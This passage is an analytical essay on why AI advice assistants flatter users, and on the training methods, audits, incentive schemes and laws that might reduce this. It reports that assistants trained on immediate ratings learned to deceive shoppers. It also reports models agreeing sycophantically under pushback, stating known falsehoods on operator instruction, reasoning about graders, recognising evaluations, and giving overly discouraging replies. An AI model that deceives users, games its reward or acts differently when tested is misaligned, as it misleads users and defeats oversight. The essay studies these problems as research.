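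If the answers differed, the notice might tell the saver that the assistant would have advised selling if she hadn't said she wanted to hold. She could reasonably ask why it hadn't given her that advice. If a company can detect that a user's hopes have changed the answer, it would do better to remove their effect than to disclose it. A notice makes more sense when the answer has changed because of a fact she can check and correct, such as the date she needs the money.

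## Evidence on changing what advisers are rewarded for

A company that can detect when a user's hopes have changed its assistant's answer could try to prevent this through training, but it would have to change what the training rewards. Researchers have tested one such change by collecting ratings after the consequences of the advice are visible. Governments have changed the rewards for human advisers through legal duties and bans on commission.

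### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants in two ways, which differed in when a rater judged the conversations. A simulated shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and be offered three whose features only the assistant can see. She asks the assistant about them, then buys one or leaves. In ordinary preference training, a rater then compares two such conversations and picks the better one. With hindsight feedback, the rater chooses only after the shopper learns whether her purchase has what she needed. A large Llama model simulated the shopper, the rater and the outcomes. The assistants were two much smaller Llama models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons per task.

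The timing of the rating matters because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper believes, which the assistant can change. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it lacked the required feature and at up to 1 if it had it, with the full mark for the cheapest suitable model. Buying nothing scored 0. If a shopper needs an 8K television, none is available and the assistant admits this, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it lies and leaves her 90% sure that one of the televisions has 8K, she expects a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it, so the lie gets the higher rating if she rates on the spot. If she rates after switching the television on, the lie scores −1 and the truth still scores 0.

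The trained models behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Under ordinary training, immediate satisfaction kept rising while real usefulness fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. Both measures rose under hindsight training. The results for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses were similar.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other:

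| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a developer. A company that compared the two assistants by asking users how they felt afterwards would have found only a tiny difference, in favour of the worse assistant. For the hindsight-trained assistant, immediate ratings correlated with how useful the advice was, but for the other there was no detectable correlation.

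Shopping for a television is an easy case, though, because the feature is either there or not and the buyer finds out at once. Participants also chose from a few set questions and read replies prepared in advance. People who bought nothing learned nothing further before giving their second rating, so an assistant that wrongly told them nothing was suitable would have been rated only slightly lower. Like patients' later ratings, hindsight feedback of this kind would miss most false alarms.

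### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Real outcomes of advice arrive too late for most training, and it would be wrong to collect ratings by letting people make bad medical decisions. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes. They argue that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user.

This works well for the television. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports 8K resolution in a share e of cases. A lie then scores e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1 on average, which is worse than the 0 for telling the truth as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

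The saver's decision about her falling shares leaves less room for error. Suppose her holding is worth $13,000 now and will be worth either $20,000 or $10,000 in eighteen months. Holding beats selling, on average, only if the chance of the good result is above 30%. If the true chance is 25%, holding is worth $12,500 and the assistant should advise her to sell. But if the simulator used in training puts the chance at 35%, holding appears to be worth $13,500, and the assistant would learn to tell every saver in her position to hold. A test for sycophancy would miss this error, because it comes from the simulator's overestimate rather than from an attempt to please anyone.

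A developer can reduce this risk by using records of real outcomes where they exist. Share price records go back decades, but there are hardly any records of what happened to people who resigned on a chatbot's advice.

Judging advice only by results also undervalues justified reassurance, because someone rating it after the outcome is known may give no credit for making the wait bearable. Raters could at least score how the wait felt separately from how things turned out.

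### Paying for honest probabilities

A developer can also reward accuracy directly. For advice that includes a probability, the usual tool is a scoring rule, which calculates a penalty from the forecast and its outcome. Under a squared-error rule, the penalty is (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an adviser is penalised by the squared error of each forecast, and believes that a start-up offering someone a job has a 30% chance of failing within two years. If the adviser says 30%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the adviser says a more soothing 10%, it is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is 0.04 higher. In general, saying q when you believe p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty, so an honest forecast always has the lowest. The rule also rewards knowledge. An adviser who gives every start-up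 the same 25% chance of failing can be right on average, with an expected penalty of about 0.19. One who can correctly sort them into equal groups with 10% and 40% chances of failing has an expected penalty of 0.165.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which adviser is more accurate. The start-up survives 70% of the time, and when it does, the soothing adviser gets the better score. Across a hundred unrelated start-ups, the honest adviser gets the better overall score about 98% of the time. But outcomes are often correlated. In a boom, nearly all the start-ups may survive, and a developer who trained an adviser on those years would reward optimism.

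Scoring rules are also less effective when the developer still rewards approval. Suppose each percentage point by which the adviser understates the risk adds 0.004 to its reward through extra approval. The adviser then gets the highest reward by saying 10% when the risk is 30%. Doubling the weight on the accuracy penalty halves the understatement, so that the adviser says 20%, but no finite weight removes it. To remove it, the developer has to stop approval from affecting the stated probability, for example by asking raters to judge only the wording of answers that give the same probability.

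A scoring rule doesn't measure whether the advice accompanying a number is balanced. An assistant could correctly say 30%, then list five reasons to take the job and none to refuse it, without affecting its score. The rule also requires an event that someone can check later. It can be used to score a prediction that a company will fail within two years, even if the person doesn't join, but not an answer to "Should I leave my job?"

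### Keeping warmth while accuracy rises

Training a model on warmer answers made it less accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, but the shopping study suggests that developers don't have to choose between warmth and accuracy. People in that study were about as satisfied at the time with the assistant that served them far better. However, the study didn't measure warmth separately, and learning that a television lacks 8K is unlikely to upset people.

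*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating support, truthfulness, calibration and users' control over their decisions as separate training targets. It proposes that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose the assistant's role: a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

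Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but ratings of single replies would not reflect that harm. They describe three ways to account for longer-term effects. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from endorsement. A developer could instead train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The method that needs the most resources is to wait for real outcomes and compare whole conversations.

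With the middle option, the assistant could learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. A known technique limits this by rewarding only changes in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 40%, rises to 55% when the assistant asks a useful question and falls to 50% after its advice. The assistant receives 0.15 for the question and loses 0.05 for the advice. If things turn out well, it receives a final 0.50. The total is 0.60, which is the real outcome, scored as 1, minus the starting 0.40. Because the intermediate predictions cancel out, the assistant gets earlier feedback on which reply helped, and what it should aim for stays the same. This protection disappears if the developer never collects the real outcome.

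Well-being may also be a weak signal to train on. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being didn't improve. If typical advice changes well-being so little, a developer would need many follow-ups to tell good advice from bad. Narrower questions, such as whether the saver had her deposit in time, would be easier to learn from.

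The opt-in design avoids paternalism, but the people most attached to reassurance may be the least likely to ask for a coach. Someone might choose the mode while calm to protect against later panic, much as Kőszegi's doctor would do better by committing to a policy in advance. But this commitment is weak if the user can switch the coach off when the panic comes.

### What the laboratories report

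Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models' behaviour follows written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should behave. Anthropic also pays people to choose between answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using many varied examples to teach the model the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. Neither description specifies how much weight user approval has in training.

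Anthropic's recent results on sycophancy are mostly encouraging. The company reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. This is an expected side effect of discouraging flattery. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring it, because protecting an anxious person with a harmless symptom from needless gloom matters as much as protecting a saver from false hope.

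Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". The score, from 1 to 10, combines how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is, so frequent mild flattery and rare dangerous agreement could get the same score.

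Progress on sycophancy doesn't guarantee progress on honesty. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false, if those instructions came from whoever had set it up. Someone who wants a flattering financial adviser could exploit this without retraining the model. Mythos 5.1 also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

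According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. It also reports improvement in long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. When OpenAI replayed conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, Astra was much less likely to repeat the mistake.

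Changing the reward can also train a model to reason about how it will be graded. Late in its training, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in around 5% of the exercises meant to teach alignment, helpfulness and honesty, even though their instructions hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't think such reasoning usually leads to cheating. But a model that is frank in what it takes to be a test may be less frank with the saver, and no one could tell from her ratings.

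### Fiduciary duty and commission bans

Some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers who sell annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into later income. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared sales on either side of borders between states with and without the duty. The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $125 on $50,000. This gain is real, but it is only about an eighth of the gap in returns between Oregon's broker clients and the target date funds they might have held, a rough comparison because the products differ.

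Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Sales were roughly five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Labor Department issued a rule extending fiduciary duty to brokers who advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by about half, partly because insurers offered more low-cost ones. A court struck the rule down in 2018. The drop in sales is good for savers if they bought a cheaper product instead, but less clearly so if they kept their money in cash.

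The United Kingdom went further and banned commissions on new investment advice from the end of 2012. Official reviews found that advisers sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions, and that product charges fell. But clients now had to pay for advice openly, and some paid more than before. The government's Financial Advice Market Review (2016) reported that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Access later partly recovered, and the regulator's surveys found that the share of adults taking regulated advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. Britain raised advisers' qualifications at the same time as it banned commission, so these effects can't be attributed to either change alone.

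These results support action against commissions in AI assistants, ideally before the assistants start arranging credit cards and investments. The access problem should also be smaller than with human advisers, because an extra conversation with a chatbot costs very little. A ban that made human advice unaffordable for someone with £20,000 wouldn't necessarily make AI advice unaffordable too.

Fiduciary duty is harder to apply to a bias that comes from training than to commissions. Its duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put other interests ahead of the client's, which fits commissions well but is a poor fit for an unintended habit of agreeing. Its duty of care, which requires competent advice based on the client's circumstances, is more promising. A company that knows approval ratings can reward false comfort, and could test for it inexpensively but doesn't, would find it hard to claim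 that it took care. This is an argument about how courts could apply the duty, and the annuity studies offer no evidence on it.

### Subscriptions, advertising and payment by results

Charging by use is worse for a worried user than a flat subscription, because the company earns more each time the user returns with the same doubt. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more conversation even when less would be better. On a flat fee, a user who asks the same question forty times costs the company more than one who asks twice, so the company has a slight incentive to settle the question.

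Advertising rewards longer conversations even if advertisers never influence an answer, as OpenAI promises. Separating the staff who sell ads from those who train the model would protect the wording of answers, but the company could still choose, among several versions of the model that all seem honest, the one that produces more conversations with room for ads. An outside check on OpenAI's promise would have to compare answers with and without a relevant advertiser, and how often each version of the model sends people elsewhere for help.

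Paying advisers by results can backfire. Suppose an adviser receives 10% of any gain on the saver's $13,000 and loses nothing if the shares fall. The adviser earns nothing if she sells, but has a one-in-four chance of earning $700 if she holds, worth $175 on average. The adviser therefore does best by telling her to hold, which costs her $500 on average. Also charging the adviser 10% of any loss would fix this, since holding would then cost the adviser $50 on average. But few companies would want to owe money to millions of customers after a market crash, and those that agreed might refuse to advise anyone in a difficult position.

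Rewarding advisers for results is even harder in health and careers than in money. An assistant rewarded when patients recover would learn to favor patients who were going to recover anyway. For someone deciding whether to resign, adviser and client could not agree in advance on what a good result would be.

### Audits that change only the user's hopes

An auditor can test an assistant's advice without knowing what the company rewards. Research on money advice still lacks an experiment that gives an assistant the same facts each time and varies only whether the client hopes to hold or sell. That experiment would also work as a routine audit.

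If the assistant recommends selling in 80% of conversations with savers who want to sell and 70% with savers who want to hold, an auditor would need about 290 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Running them would cost little for a company, and a university could afford it. Detecting a two-percentage-point gap would take about 25 times as many conversations.

An assistant that told everyone to hold would have a gap of zero, so a zero gap isn't enough to pass the audit. The audit also needs cases with different correct answers, which independent experts should decide before seeing any replies.

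Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. A plain question about savings should look less like a test than Apollo's staged scenarios did, but hundreds of tidy questions from an auditor may still reveal that they are part of one.

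One method that could help comes from OpenAI, which took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier part of each exchange and had a new model produce the last step. A judge asked to pick out the real version chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when perfect imitation would have given 50%. A company could do the same with real requests for advice, if users consented, and change only the sentence that reveals the user's preference. Outside auditors can't easily do this because they don't have the conversations, so a law requiring audits would also need to settle what data auditors may see.

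Anderson and colleagues recommend running the same tests after each major update and checking whether some groups of users get more agreement than others. Repeating the tests matters as much as making them independent, because an assistant that passes can become more flattering after an update.

### What the law covers

American states have come closest to identifying the problem. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other AI companies, warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" could break existing state laws. They asked for independent audits, with auditors free to publish their findings without the companies' approval. The letter creates no new duty, but attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, and a company that has been warned will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

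California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human where users might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. It does not regulate the quality of advice on subjects such as pensions. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 had a similar purpose but went further. They covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, barred providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, and called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Rules like these do more for users who return every night for reassurance than for users who receive a single wrong answer.

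The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. The word "purposefully" fits a chatbot built to promote a worse fund, but it is much harder to apply to behaviour that the developer never intended and may have tried to remove. EU consumer law against misleading commercial practices doesn't generally require intent, but it applies to dealings between traders and consumers over products, so it is more useful against a biased shopping recommendation than against bad advice to quit a job.

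Financial regulation depends mainly on who is giving the advice. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, told its member firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI, so a broker has the same duties when a chatbot talks to its clients. But ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warned investors in 2025 that public AI tools are not authorised or supervised to give investment advice. In the United States, the law on investment advisers covers people paid to advise on securities, and the Supreme Court decided in 1985 that it does not cover publishers of impersonal newsletters. An assistant that uses the saver's bank statements and the date she needs her deposit seems much less like such a newsletter, because its advice is tailored to her.
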